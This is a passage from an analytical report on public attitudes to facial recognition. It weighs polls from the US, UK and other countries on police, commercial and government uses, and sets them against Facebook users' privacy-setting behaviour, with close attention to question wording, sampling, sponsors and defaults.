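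These margins are also minimums, because the formula assumes that the pollster drew people at random and that everyone answered. Harris warned in 2003 that refusals, question wording and weighting were "probably more serious" sources of error, and by 2006 it said pollsters should avoid the term "margin of error". Corning and Singer cite a study that put the average response rate of national media polls at 22 percent, and they expect that people who worry most about privacy are the most likely to refuse. If so, every wave overstates support. Response rates were also declining, and if these people became more likely to refuse over the years, the trend would be wrong too.

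### Two British waves

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, have twice surveyed the public about AI. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) covers the first survey, of 4,010 adults in England, Scotland and Wales in November and December 2022. To keep the questionnaire short, the institutes asked each person about facial recognition either at borders or in policing, so only about half of the sample judged police use. For the second survey, they questioned 3,513 adults between 25 October and 24 November 2024 and included Northern Ireland.

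Respondents in 2022 and 2024 rated how beneficial each technology was and, separately, how much it concerned them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 91 percent thought police face recognition beneficial in 2024 and 39 percent were concerned about it, so at least 30 percent held both views. Both shares had risen since 2022, but the share who were concerned had risen more. A question that made people choose between favouring and opposing the technology would not have shown this.

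The institutes also subtracted each person's concern rating from their benefit rating. For police face recognition, the average result fell from 1.23 to 1.17, or 0.03 a year. Views of other uses of AI also became less favourable. The score for software that looks for signs of cancer in scans fell four times as much, from 1.58 to 1.34, and the share of people concerned about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44 to 59 percent.

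Broader unease about AI is the more likely cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after interviewing began in 2022, and in both waves the institutes told respondents that the technologies in the survey used AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls the comparison indicative rather than conclusive, partly because the second sample deliberately included more people on low incomes, with few digital skills, or from Black and Asian backgrounds. Weighting corrects for this imperfectly.

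The UK government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* also puts answers to different questions side by side. It mentions that around 70 percent of people supported police use in criminal investigations in 2019, and then that 91 percent found it beneficial in the recent survey. The 21-point difference doesn't show that support rose, because people can find a tool useful to the police and still not want the police to have it. The 2019 survey also included a question about day-to-day policing with safeguards, which 49 percent supported, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology*. Starting from that figure would double the apparent rise to 42 points.

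### What a fresh sample leaves out

Because all of these surveys are repeated cross-sections, they can hide a great deal of individual switching. If support among voters rises from 42 to 48 percent, 6 percent of voters may have become supporters while nobody else changed their mind, or 20 percent may have become supporters while 14 percent stopped being supporters. The public's views would be fairly stable in the first case but very unsettled in the second.

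Morning Consult also reports that support grew especially fast among young voters, whose views are now closer to those of older voters. But many of the young voters of 2019 had left that age group by 2025, so this growth could have happened even if few of them changed their minds.

A national average can also hide growing disagreement between groups. Republicans were 6 points more likely than Democrats to support facial recognition in 2019 and 12 points more likely in 2025. Donald Trump was president in both years, so the president's party alone cannot explain why the gap widened. The change may have more to do with how his administration was using the technology by 2025, including for immigration enforcement.

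Opinion can also shift and then shift back between two waves of a survey. In Harris's polls, support for monitoring phones and email fell from 54 percent in September 2001 to 36 percent in February 2004, then rose to 52 percent in July 2006. Morning Consult's six-year gap could hide a similar change, since it covers the protests over George Floyd's killing, the technology companies' pauses on sales to the police and the dispute over face recognition at the IRS. In March 2022 the company found voters opposed, by 45 to 39 percent, to the federal government using face recognition for online accounts, but that question is too different to fill the gap.

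The meaning of "facial recognition" has also changed. In 2001, people might have pictured a camera over a stadium gate. In focus groups held by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, many participants explained their comfort with biometrics by citing unlocking a phone or getting into a bank account. If more Americans associated the term with their phones in 2025 than in 2019, general support could have grown without anyone becoming happier about the police or strangers identifying them.

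### What the word "terrorists" does to the figures

Support is about 80 percent when pollsters mention suspected terrorists and under 50 percent when they name no purpose. The mention of terrorists may not explain the whole difference, because the polls were taken years apart and nearly a third of Morning Consult's 2018 sample didn't take a side, while almost everyone in the Harris polls did.

Corning and Singer found that Americans defend civil liberties more firmly in the abstract than when a pollster names a particular threat. They describe a CBS poll question about whether cameras on city streets were a good idea. When CBS mentioned reducing crime, a little over half of respondents approved of the cameras in 1998, and a similar share did in 2002. In July 2005 CBS mentioned the threat of terrorism instead, and 71 percent approved. But that poll came days after the London bombings, so the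 new wording and the attack could both have raised support.

Experiments avoid that problem because every group answers at the same time. In a 2013 Pew experiment, 41 percent favoured a government programme of collecting phone and email data when interviewers mentioned court approval and anti-terrorism efforts, compared with 16 percent when interviewers described the programme differently. Pew varied several details at once, so the mention of anti-terrorism efforts alone does not explain the gap.

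A survey from the last week of September 2001 suggests that people were much less enthusiastic about facial scanning once they had heard about its secrecy and mistakes, even when terrorists were mentioned. Harris Interactive, the company behind the Harris Poll, conducted it for Identix, which sold fingerprint scanners. Interviewers said that a facial scan at airports would check people against known criminals and terrorists, but also that it worked without anyone's permission or knowledge and was more prone to error than a finger scan. Only 28 percent called it extremely or very valuable, and a further 44 percent somewhat valuable. Days earlier, 86 percent of another sample had favoured scanning for terrorists. The two questions differed, since "valuable" is not the same as "in favour", and Identix stood to gain if facial scans compared badly with finger scans.

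The Harris results can still be compared over time because the company kept its wording the same. But the 80 percent figure measures support for using facial recognition to catch terrorists, so quoting it as support for facial recognition in general would be misleading.

### Did alarm spread?

Support in the Harris surveys started high and fell, but the fall was over by 2003, seven years before Facebook announced Tag Suggestions. In 2013, two years after the outcry over that feature, support for scanning crowds was almost exactly what it had been in 2004. This timing does not fit the idea that specialists' warnings gradually persuaded the public, which should have lowered support as the warnings spread and kept it low.

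Many Americans evidently supported the new surveillance powers from the start while also worrying about their abuse. In September 2001, 79 percent told Harris they had high or moderate concern that judges would not look closely enough at the reasons for surveillance, and 76 percent said the same in February 2006. Confidence that the police would use their new powers properly fell from 87 to 73 percent in the first six months but had risen to 76 percent by February 2004, as MrWeb's *Continued Support for 'Homeland Security' Measures* (2004) reports.

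Morning Consult's figures are consistent with growing public alarm for ten months between 2018 and 2019, but its later figures contradict that pattern. The British surveys fit it better, because concern about police use rose between 2022 and 2024, though the share of people who saw a benefit also rose.

None of these series covers the subject of the Tag Suggestions dispute, which was a company computing faceprints from holiday photographs. People could have kept approving of searches for terrorists while turning against Facebook. In 2025 only 37 percent of American voters approved of social media companies using facial recognition, while majorities approved of police and airport security using it. The series contain no figure on such companies from before December 2010, so they cannot show whether approval of them had fallen or had always been low.

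## Surveys that compare uses, countries and groups

In an early poll in June 2011, the month of the outcry over Tag Suggestions, the consumer survey panel Valued Opinions (2011) asked Facebook users what they thought of the face recognition feature. Among the American respondents, 35 percent disliked the feature, 35 percent did not mind it and 16.5 percent liked it.

The poll's sample was weak because panel members take surveys in exchange for gift vouchers. It missed people who would not trade information about themselves for a small reward, and who may be the most likely to dislike having their faces analysed. The poll covered 1,000 adults, but the company's press release omits how many were American and what the other 13.5 percent answered. Dislike was twice as common as liking. Chance would be unlikely to produce a gap that large even among a hundred people, but a bias in who joined the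 panel could.

The people who "don't mind" are also hard to classify. According to the press release, a majority disliked the feature or did not mind it, but the same figures show that a majority liked it or did not mind it. Still, the poll suggests that dislike was already common among ordinary users when the specialists complained, though it can't show when that dislike began.

### Who is using it

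In June 2019, Pew asked more than 4,000 American adults about several users of facial recognition. Security Magazine's *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement* reports that 56 percent trusted law enforcement agencies at least somewhat to use it responsibly, though only 17 percent trusted them strongly. Technology companies were trusted by 36 percent and advertisers by 18 percent.

Pew also asked whether particular uses were acceptable.

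| Use | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Police assessing security threats in public places | 59% | 15% |
| Landlords tracking who enters and leaves a building | 36% | 34% |
| Employers recording staff attendance | 30% | 41% |
| Advertisers watching how people react to public displays | 15% | 54% |

These shares include the 13 percent of adults who had never heard of facial recognition. Without them, acceptance of police use rises to about 68 percent, and objection to advertisers' use rises to about 62 percent.

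The use that Americans disliked most, measuring people's reactions to advertising displays, doesn't require identifying anyone, so fear of losing anonymity can't fully explain their answers. They may have been considering who benefits. Vanian (2019), in *Most Americans Distrust Companies Using Facial Recognition Technology*, quotes Pew's Aaron Smith, who thought Americans would give up some privacy if they felt it protected them from terrorism or violent crime.

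Private companies' use of facial recognition can also win approval, depending on its purpose. *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (Kugler, 2023) cites an earlier survey in which 59 percent of Americans were comfortable with a shop using the technology to spot known shoplifters, but only 26 percent with a shop using it to target advertising. Sixty percent were comfortable with a concert venue looking for a performer's known stalkers, compared with 32 percent for a homeowners' association monitoring its own streets. Pew's results are often summarized as showing that people trust the police and distrust companies, which leaves out this difference between purposes.

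### What it is for

Kugler's newer survey, from October 2022, varied the purpose of facial recognition and kept the user roughly constant. In it, 958 American adults rated fifteen possible government uses, shown one at a time in random order, on a four-point scale from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable", with no neutral option. Respondents came from a commercial panel, with quotas to match the census for age, sex, region, education, race and ethnicity.

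| Government use | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Searching a city's live cameras for a missing child | Over 80% |
| Finding a murder suspect among driver's licence photos | Over 78% |
| Watching live airport cameras for known security threats | 78% |
| Identifying travellers at customs, or an unconscious hospital patient | Over 75% |
| Checking people entering a high school | 72% |
| Naming a suspected car thief from a photo | 72% |
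| Searching a city's live cameras for the same car thief | 69% |
| Naming a witness to a murder | 63% |
| Scanning a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants | 54% |
| Identifying people at a free show in a park, a political rally or a support group | Under 40% |

Most respondents were also uncomfortable with a camera system that would identify jaywalkers and post them a fine.

Most people disliked the use of face recognition at the show in the park, even though the city only sent the audience requests for donations and advertisements for later shows. That scenario does not raise the obvious fears about political freedom and medical privacy that the rally and the support group do. Kugler concludes that people accept face recognition where they already expect a check on who comes in, such as an airport or a school, and resist it in places open to everyone. This fits Nissenbaum's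 theory, which would treat a customs hall and a park as different settings even though strangers can see a person's face in both.

Kugler ran a second study in which people first read negative information about the technology's accuracy. They still distinguished between uses in much the same way and remained comfortable with the targeted ones.

### Live cameras and recorded pictures

The EU's AI Act restricts live face recognition more tightly than searches of recorded footage, but Kugler's respondents hardly distinguished between them. In one of the two car theft scenarios, the detective learned the suspect's name from a still picture, and in the other, the software searched every public camera in the city for his current location. Comfort was only 3.3 percentage points lower for the live search.

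British respondents seem to distinguish more sharply between police uses of facial recognition. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned a survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in January 2025. According to the UK government's report on it, 81 percent thought it always or usually acceptable for police to compare a picture from a crime scene with their database, while 59 percent said the same of a camera van scanning passers-by for suspects on a watchlist.

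But the two scenarios differ in more than timing. The first begins with a crime and a picture of the suspect, while the second leaves out what the people on the watchlist have done. When the survey named specific crimes, the gap between live and recorded searches was small for all of them. Much of the apparent objection to live scanning may be uncertainty about what the police are using it for.

The seriousness of the crime matters even to the firmest opponents. Eight percent of respondents said that police should never use live cameras to find suspects. When the survey listed offences, 54 percent of this group accepted them for murder cases and 52 percent for terrorism, and only 30 percent still ruled them out for every offence. Acceptance also varied by location. Seventy-nine percent of respondents thought live scanning always or usually acceptable in areas with a lot of crime, compared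 with 36 percent in areas with little. When respondents ticked the places where they would accept it, 81 percent chose airports, 64 percent protests, 45 percent parks and 37 percent residential streets.

The report's headline figures are higher than these, at 97 percent acceptance for searches of recorded images and 88 percent for live searches for suspects. Both totals include people who answered "sometimes acceptable", so someone who would allow live scanning only after a terrorist attack counts as accepting it.

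### An officer with a phone

The least popular police use of facial recognition in Britain is when an officer stops someone in the street, photographs them with a phone and checks the picture against a police database. Only half of the Home Office's respondents thought this always or usually acceptable, and 11 percent thought it never acceptable, although it involves the fewest faces of any police use.

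A second British survey found the same order. In February 2025 the ICO questioned 3,216 adults online, and 61 percent were comfortable with an officer using a phone in this way, compared with 72 percent for live cameras used to look for suspects at large events and 77 percent for searches of recorded footage. People in the ICO's focus groups worried that "bad apples" might misuse such a tool. Comfort rose when the survey explained the legal grounds an officer would need.

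The public seems to give more weight to how much depends on one person's discretion than to how many people a system scans. Campaigners usually emphasise the number scanned, which is lowest for the phone of the three. Fear of individual discretion also featured in the American dispute over Flock's cameras.

The ICO also asked about verification. Seventy-one percent were comfortable with unlocking a phone by face, the same share as for border control at airports, and 68 percent were comfortable with banks using facial recognition for secure login. Sixty-three percent were comfortable with police use in general, only eight points fewer than for unlocking a phone, although privacy specialists see a fundamental difference between verification and identification. Another form of verification, pupils paying for school lunches by face, made 35 percent uncomfortable, about twice the share who were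 uncomfortable with police use. People in the focus groups disliked the use of the technology on children generally.

### Four countries and a vague question

In *Facial Recognition*, Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues (2020) surveyed 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States in August and September 2019. They asked whether people accepted or opposed the use of facial recognition "in public", without saying who would use it or why.

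| | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept its use in public | 50% | 37% | 39% | 35% |
| Oppose its use in public | 22% | 39% | 33% | 38% |
| Think it increases security | 62% | 54% | 62% | 64% |
| Think it increases convenience | 65% | 22% | 20% | 30% |
| Think it increases surveillance | 27% | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| Think it increases privacy violations | 31% | 48% | 39% | 44% |
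| Trust government institutions a lot | 61% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

China is the outlier, while acceptance in the other three countries differs by only four points. In Pew's survey from the same summer, Americans' acceptance was 44 points higher for police looking for threats than for advertisers looking for reactions. At least among these Western countries, the use seems to matter much more than the country. The vague wording also lowered acceptance. Thirty-five percent of Americans accepted facial recognition "in public", but in Pew's survey 59 percent accepted it when the police were assessing threats there.

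Chinese respondents were much more likely than Americans to expect convenience and to trust their government. They were slightly less likely to believe in the security benefits, so that belief doesn't explain China's result. One possible reason for the result is that they gave the answers they thought were safe. Only 7 percent declined to answer the question about trust in government, compared with 5 to 8 percent elsewhere, but a cautious person might prefer a loyal answer to a refusal.

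Steinacker and colleagues then estimated which beliefs were associated with acceptance, holding age, gender and education constant. In all four countries, people who saw a threat to privacy were less accepting, and people who expected more security or efficiency were more accepting. People who expected convenience were more accepting everywhere except Germany. In Germany and Britain, those who thought the technology increased surveillance were also more accepting. Some British respondents may have seen this as a benefit, since 44 percent of the British sample supported government surveillance. These are associations, and people may credit the technology with advantages because they already like it.

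The researchers recruited respondents through offers inside more than a hundred phone apps. The offers promised small rewards and did not reveal the topic in advance, which kept enthusiasts and opponents from selecting themselves, but the method still favours younger people who use apps a lot. There are few other surveys to compare this one with. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of attitudes to AI, found that only about a tenth covered several countries and more than a quarter were about the United States.

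### Race, age, party and trust in the police

Vanian reports that in Pew's 2019 survey, 61 percent of white Americans and 41 percent of Black Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly. Three years later, Kugler found that race and ethnicity had little relationship to people's comfort with the technology.

The two results may be compatible, because Pew asked about trust in the police, while Kugler averaged fifteen uses that included hospitals, schools and missing children. Someone who distrusts the police has no particular reason to object to a hospital identifying an unconscious patient. Smith also said people's views of the technology closely followed their views of law enforcement.

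The Home Office survey supports that explanation. It found that 81 percent of people who trusted the police completely supported police use, compared with 72 percent of those who trusted them somewhat, 46 percent of those who did not trust them very much and 30 percent of those who did not trust them at all. White respondents were more likely than others to support police use, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid an area with live cameras. Across the whole sample, 17 percent would consider avoiding such an area or spending less time there, and another 4 percent would stay away altogether.

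Age has the most consistent effect. Younger adults were less favourable to police use of facial recognition in both the Pew and Home Office surveys. The ICO found that 56 percent of people aged 18 to 35 thought society benefited from it, compared with 72 percent of those over 75. This counts against the idea that people who grew up with tagging and face unlocking will care less about privacy. But the difference may be due to age rather than generation, since older people may worry more about crime. Only surveys that follow the same generation for decades could show which explanation is right.

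More educated Americans were more comfortable with the government uses in Kugler's survey, but British graduates were more likely than others to oppose police use.

Party differences also depend on the question. Democrats trusted the police less than Republicans did in Pew's survey, but in Kugler's survey Democrats were more comfortable with government use than independents were. Kugler's respondents answered while a Democrat was president, and many of the uses the survey covered did not involve the police.

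### Does familiarity bring comfort?

The ICO found that people tended to be most comfortable with the biometric technologies they knew best, as we would expect if people simply get used to face recognition. Its focus groups suggest a reason. Participants often said that searching recorded footage "felt no different" from what they assumed the police already did. People who believe a practice already exists may hear a question about allowing it as a question about ending it.

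In the Home Office survey, too, searches of recorded images were the best known and most accepted police use, while facial recognition on an officer's phone was the least known and least accepted. Live scanning for vulnerable people was an exception to this pattern. Fewer respondents had heard much about it than about live scanning for suspects (14 percent compared with 22 percent), but slightly more accepted it, apparently because they sympathised with its purpose.

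A comparison over time gives less support to the idea that people grow comfortable with facial recognition as they get used to it. The ICO compared its results with those of a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Awareness that a face can unlock a phone had risen from 55 to 92 percent, but comfort with verifying one's identity by face had risen only from 61 to 65 percent. Comfort with fingerprints, an older and more familiar method, had apparently fallen from 83 to 73 percent. The ICO warns that the questions differed, so the small changes may mean nothing. Each survey also asked about comfort only among people who knew of the technology, and those who had learned of it since 2019 may have been warier than the early users. Even so, if habituation were happening on a large scale, comfort should have risen by more than four points over six years in which almost everyone came to know of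 face unlocking.

### Licence plate cameras in September 2026

Americans who had become familiar with Flock's cameras by the autumn of 2026 had often done so through stories of abuse. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters from 10 to 14 September, with extra interviews among minority groups. Sixty-one percent had heard about the cameras, and 62 percent were concerned about their use. Opponents of police use outnumbered supporters by 23 points and 17 percent were unsure, which implies:

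support = (100 − 17 − 23) / 2 = 30 percent

opposition = 30 + 23 = 53 percent

Most Republicans (55 percent), Democrats (66 percent) and independents (70 percent) were concerned. This concern across parties matches the cancellations by both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning towns. Republicans who identified with Donald Trump's MAGA movement were the only group in which supporters outnumbered opponents, by 46 to 40 percent. Men were more likely than women to be concerned, but women were twice as likely as men to say they did not know enough to answer.

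The poll asked about "Flock cameras" by name a few weeks after The Washington Post reported on alleged stalking by officers. Some respondents were probably judging the company, and a neutral description of licence plate readers might have drawn less opposition. But when respondents were asked to pick three concerns from a list of eight, only about a quarter of both men and women chose stalking. A third of respondents chose the collection of information about people not suspected of any crime, and the same share chose collection without consent.

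Navigator Research also presented an argument about safety alongside the statement that fighting crime should not require constant surveillance of everyone, and 55 percent agreed with the statement. That wording makes disagreement uncomfortable, yet the share was barely higher than the 53 percent who opposed the cameras when asked plainly. The slogan alone therefore does not explain the opposition in September, but a single poll cannot show how much of it existed before the scandals.

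### Who paid for the poll

Many of these surveys have sponsors with an interest in the answer.

| Survey | Run or commissioned by | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Tag Suggestions, 2011 | Valued Opinions, a commercial panel | 1,000 volunteers rewarded with vouchers |
| Pew, 2019 | An independent research centre | Over 4,000 adults, representative sample |
| Four countries, 2019 | Two universities | 6,633 app users |
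| Government uses, 2022 | A university law professor | 958 panel members, census quotas |
| Police use, January 2025 | The Home Office | 3,920 people, random sample |
| Biometrics, February 2025 | The data protection regulator | 3,216 members of online panels |
| London, 2026 | Face Int, a face verification company | Londoners |
| Flock, September 2026 | A project that publishes advice on political messages | 1,000 registered voters and extra interviews |

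The Home Office survey has the best sample, because its contractor had recruited the panel from randomly chosen addresses and people could not volunteer. Forty percent of those invited took part. But the Home Office was paying for more camera vans, and it consulted police chiefs and an independent ethics group about the questionnaire.

The London poll came from Face Int, a company with the opposite interest. It sells what it calls "privacy-first" verification, so it gains if customers worry about its rivals. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports that two-thirds of Londoners feared that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people and that 72 percent wanted the public to have a say in how the technology is used. At the time, the British Transport Police had been testing live facial recognition at railway stations for six months without a confirmed match. A campaigner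 told Jaffer that the "vast majority" opposed being treated like guinea pigs. But 70 percent of those polled supported some police use, although more than half thought it needed a clear public benefit and strong safeguards.

A vendor with a reason to stress the risks found 70 percent in favour of some use, while the ministry found 64 percent support and the regulator 63 percent comfort. The sponsors seem to have influenced the level of support less than which worries they asked about and which figures they publicised. McDonald (2026), in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, led with a national poll in which over 60 percent feared that live recognition would wrongly implicate them. The Home Office put support first, but 68 percent of its respondents chose misuse or hacking from a list of concerns, 49 percent chose false identification, and only 23 percent said that police use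 made them feel safer.

Findings that people approve of the existing rules call for particular caution. The ICO found that 48 percent of people thought current regulation of police use was appropriate, and 38 percent were neutral. But *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, which King's College London produced with the civil liberties group Liberty, reports that a June 2025 survey of over 2,000 adults found significant gaps in public knowledge of how little regulation there is.

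### What most people object to

Outright majority objection is less common than campaigners' letters would suggest, but it does occur.

| Use | Result | Place and year |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in schools | 67% opposed | UK, 2019 |
| Facial recognition on public transport | 61% opposed | UK, 2019 |
| Advertisers watching reactions to displays | 54% not acceptable | US, 2019 |
| A city identifying people at a show, rally or support group | Under 40% comfortable | US, 2022 |
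| Identifying and fining jaywalkers | Majority uncomfortable | US, 2022 |
| Police use of Flock cameras | About 53% opposed | US, 2026 |

The first two figures are from the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2019 survey, as cited by Steinacker and colleagues. They only appear to conflict with later answers. In 2025, 70 percent of the Home Office's respondents accepted live cameras at train and bus stations, but the question specified that the police would use them. Similarly, 72 percent of Kugler's respondents were comfortable with a high school checking who came in.

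In most of these cases, the system would collect information about people who were doing nothing wrong, in places where they didn't expect an identity check, and for a purpose they considered trivial or didn't know. Americans can object to this and still want the police to search for a murderer. But opposition to Flock's cameras shows that fighting crime does not always outweigh that objection.

Pollsters have asked about smart glasses more often than about the use of face recognition in them to name strangers. YouGov's *Would you support or oppose a ban on smart glasses* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the glasses as having built-in cameras and internet connectivity. YouGov (2026) had used the same wording on 3 March. Respondents might support a ban with only secret filming in mind, or oppose one without knowing that the glasses could identify people.

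The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* describes forums in the United States and India. Participants in both countries strongly supported letting users control data collection, though they differed over the role of government. User control would not help passers-by, who may not notice the device. In the *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*, a survey by the commercial site Security.org, only 20 percent of adults were very confident they could recognise smart glasses in public. Among people aged 60 and over, 29 percent were at least somewhat confident, compared with 66 percent of those under 30.

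## What users did with their settings

What people do can contradict what they tell pollsters. In a 2013 Pew survey, more than half of American Facebook users disliked appearing in pictures without their permission, according to AFP's *'Dislikes' fail to keep people off Facebook* (2014). Yet they still used a site where friends could post such pictures at any time. Records of what users hid, removed or switched off help to check the polls, but most users did nothing, and their inaction is hard to interpret.

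### Six years of student profiles

*Silent Listeners* (Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti, 2012) provides the longest record, covering 5,076 members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network from November 2005 to May 2011. Facebook originally numbered the accounts on each university network in sequence, so the researchers, who had also run the campus face recognition experiment, could find almost every member by stepping through the numbers. They took seven snapshots of the profiles, using an account that belonged to the network but had no friends. Anything this account could see was also visible to thousands of students, staff and graduates.

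The 2005 snapshot contained 6,142 valid profiles, and the panel consists of those that also appeared in all six later snapshots. Most of the excluded profiles were missing from only one snapshot, which suggests download errors rather than people leaving Facebook.

The researchers recorded whether each profile showed any of twelve items to the network. These are eight of them.

| Item visible to the network | Nov 2005 | Mar 2008 | Oct 2009 | Nov 2010 | May 2011 |
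|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdate | 86% | 57% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| High school | 86% | 54% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 36% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 39% | 14% | 37% | 36% |
| Favourite films | 66% | 38% | 13% | 26% | 26% |
| Political views | 60% | 37% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Phone number | 34% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Home address | 12% | 9% | 8% | 10% | 7% |

All twelve items were less visible in 2009 than in 2005, and the decline sped up. The share of the panel showing a birthdate fell by about 11 percentage points a year until November 2007, then by about 22 points a year until October 2009.

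Because the panel followed the same people, newcomers with different habits can't explain the fall. But most members were undergraduates in 2005, and by 2009 many would have been looking for work. Their audience had also grown, as the number of profiles the researchers found on the network rose from 6,380 to 15,024. A student who thought it fine for classmates to know her birthday, but not future employers, could have hidden it without changing her mind about who should see it.

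Stutzman and colleagues could not tell whether a missing item had been hidden or deleted. They think hiding was more common, because surveys from those years also found people choosing stricter settings.

Carnegie Mellon's students were probably more active than most users in changing their settings. *A Walk in Facebook* (2009), which sampled users from across the site, estimated that 84 percent of users had left four basic privacy settings at their open defaults. These settings differed from the ones in the student research and controlled such things as whether strangers could see a user's photo or list of friends. The two results therefore don't conflict, but it is risky to treat the students' caution as typical.

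### How two redesigns reversed the trend

Between October 2009 and November 2010, several items became more visible again. Facebook made two changes during that period. On 9 December 2009 it introduced new privacy controls, with a step-by-step guide to choosing them. The FTC later alleged that the guide did not adequately disclose that some of users' existing choices would be overridden, including limiting their friend list to friends.

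On 19 April 2010 Facebook began turning parts of the profile into links to public pages. It asked a user who had typed in the name of a favourite band, for example, to link to the band's page. The screen offered "Link All", "Ask Me Later" and, in smaller type, a way to choose pages individually, but it had no button for refusing.

The items that Facebook converted in this way included high school, hometown, interests, music, books and films, and all six became more visible. Facebook did not convert birthdates and political views, which continued to disappear from public view. This contrast within the same people's profiles is good evidence that the redesign caused the reversal. If users had become more relaxed about privacy in general, birthdates should have been affected too. Home addresses fit this explanation less well, because their visibility also rose slightly before falling again,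 although a street address is unlikely to have a fan page.

By May 2011, 41 percent of the panel showed a hometown, three times as many as in October 2009. Some may have been happy to link to it, but those who had previously hidden it had more likely not noticed that it was showing, or had given up correcting the setting. A researcher with only the 2009 and 2011 figures might have concluded that students had come to approve of strangers knowing where they grew up.

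### Less for strangers, more for Facebook

Users showed less to strangers but probably told their friends much more. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers could not see what panel members shared privately. Stutzman and colleagues point out that a Facebook profile had more than three times as many fields in 2012 as in 2005. Users could also post several times a day, and friends could add information by tagging them in photos and at places. In 2011 Facebook disclosed that the amount its average user shared was doubling every year.

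A survey by Pew Research Center (2013) found that American teenagers also took various steps to restrict their profiles, but that they were more likely in 2012 than in 2006 to share each of the five kinds of personal information measured in both years.

Facebook received everything that users showed only to friends, and other companies received some of it. By 2011, for example, only 13 percent of the Carnegie Mellon panel showed their birthdates to the network. Yet Stutzman and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 9,000 popular Facebook apps, which counted 138 million permission requests for users' birthdays. Advertisers could not read the private fields but could target ads based on their contents.

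Stutzman and colleagues suggest that detailed settings may have contributed to this. In laboratory experiments, people who feel in control of their information disclose more of it, and a menu for choosing which friends can see a post draws attention away from the company that stores it. The researchers do not claim to have shown that this happened on Facebook.

For the dispute over face tagging, it matters more that most of these settings controlled what other people could see. A user could hide a photo from strangers, but not from the company that computed faceprints from it. The students' growing caution is therefore strong evidence of how they felt about strangers, but very little evidence of whether they minded Facebook recognising them.

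### Friend lists in New York

*Facebook users have become much more private* (Dey, Jelveh and Ross, 2012) examined the public Facebook profiles of 1.4 million New Yorkers in March 2010 and again in June 2011. The share who hid their friend lists rose from 17.2 to 52.6 percent. According to NYU-Poly's *Facebook Users Take a Sharp Turn Toward Privacy*, the share who hid every category the researchers checked, including age, hometown and relationship status, rose from 12 to 33 percent.

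That is a rise of 28 points a year for friend lists, nearly three times as fast as the steepest change in the Harris polls on face recognition. Behaviour can change this quickly because a company can make settings easier to use. Ross credited both a redesign of Facebook's privacy options during the study and greater public awareness after a surge of critical news stories, but the study could not separate their effects.

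The timing of the first crawl may also exaggerate the change. It came three months after the redesign that, according to the FTC, overrode some users' restrictions on their friend lists, so some New Yorkers may have been restoring a setting they had already chosen.

New Yorkers were hiding their hometowns at about the same time as more Carnegie Mellon panel members were displaying theirs, but the two studies measured different audiences. The New York researchers saw what users showed to everyone, while the Carnegie Mellon researchers saw what users showed to their university network.

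New York users were not necessarily typical either. *Analysis of publicly disclosed information in Facebook profiles* (2017) covers 479,000 profiles collected between March and June 2012. Users left their friend list public most often and their birthday least often. On average, they left more than four items public.

### Removing one's name from a photo

Untagging is more closely related to face recognition, because people do it in response to a particular picture. Pew Research Center's *Privacy management on social media sites* reports that 37 percent of American adults with a social media profile had removed their names from tagged photos by spring 2011, up from 30 percent in 2009. The share was 49 percent among those under 30 and 16 percent among those aged 65 and over. Pew's *Teens, Social Media, and Privacy* reports that 45 percent of teenage users had untagged themselves in 2012.

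Pew linked the increase to automated tagging, but the timing gives this only limited support. Interviewers asked the question in April and May 2011, just before the outcry over Tag Suggestions, when the feature had existed for less than five months. People also tend to be more likely to have ever removed a tag as they spend more years on a site and appear in more pictures. Comment deletion, which had nothing to do with face recognition, rose by a similar amount, from 36 to 44 percent.

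People remove tags for many reasons, including vanity, but more than a third of users had at some point rejected a friend's decision to name them. That share is far higher than one would expect from Facebook's reports of few complaints. Facebook also said it stopped using a photo for someone's faceprint once that person's tag was removed, so untagging could weaken a user's faceprint even if the user had never heard of faceprints.

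### "More than a third" had it switched on

The most direct figure on the use of Facebook's face recognition comes from the company's November 2021 announcement that it was ending the feature. Pesenti (2021) wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had "opted in". That was about 640 million people, according to DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system*. Facebook also said it would delete more than a billion faceprints, so hundreds of millions of them must have belonged to people who did not use the site every day.

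The default can determine such a number almost regardless of what users want. Suppose that a share s of users never touch a setting, and that a share a of the others want it on. The share who have it on is then:

on by default: s + (1 − s) × a

off by default: (1 − s) × a

If 84 percent of users keep the default, as in the 2009 study of basic settings, and the rest are evenly divided between wanting the feature on and off, 92 percent will have it on when it is on by default and 8 percent when it is off by default, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases.

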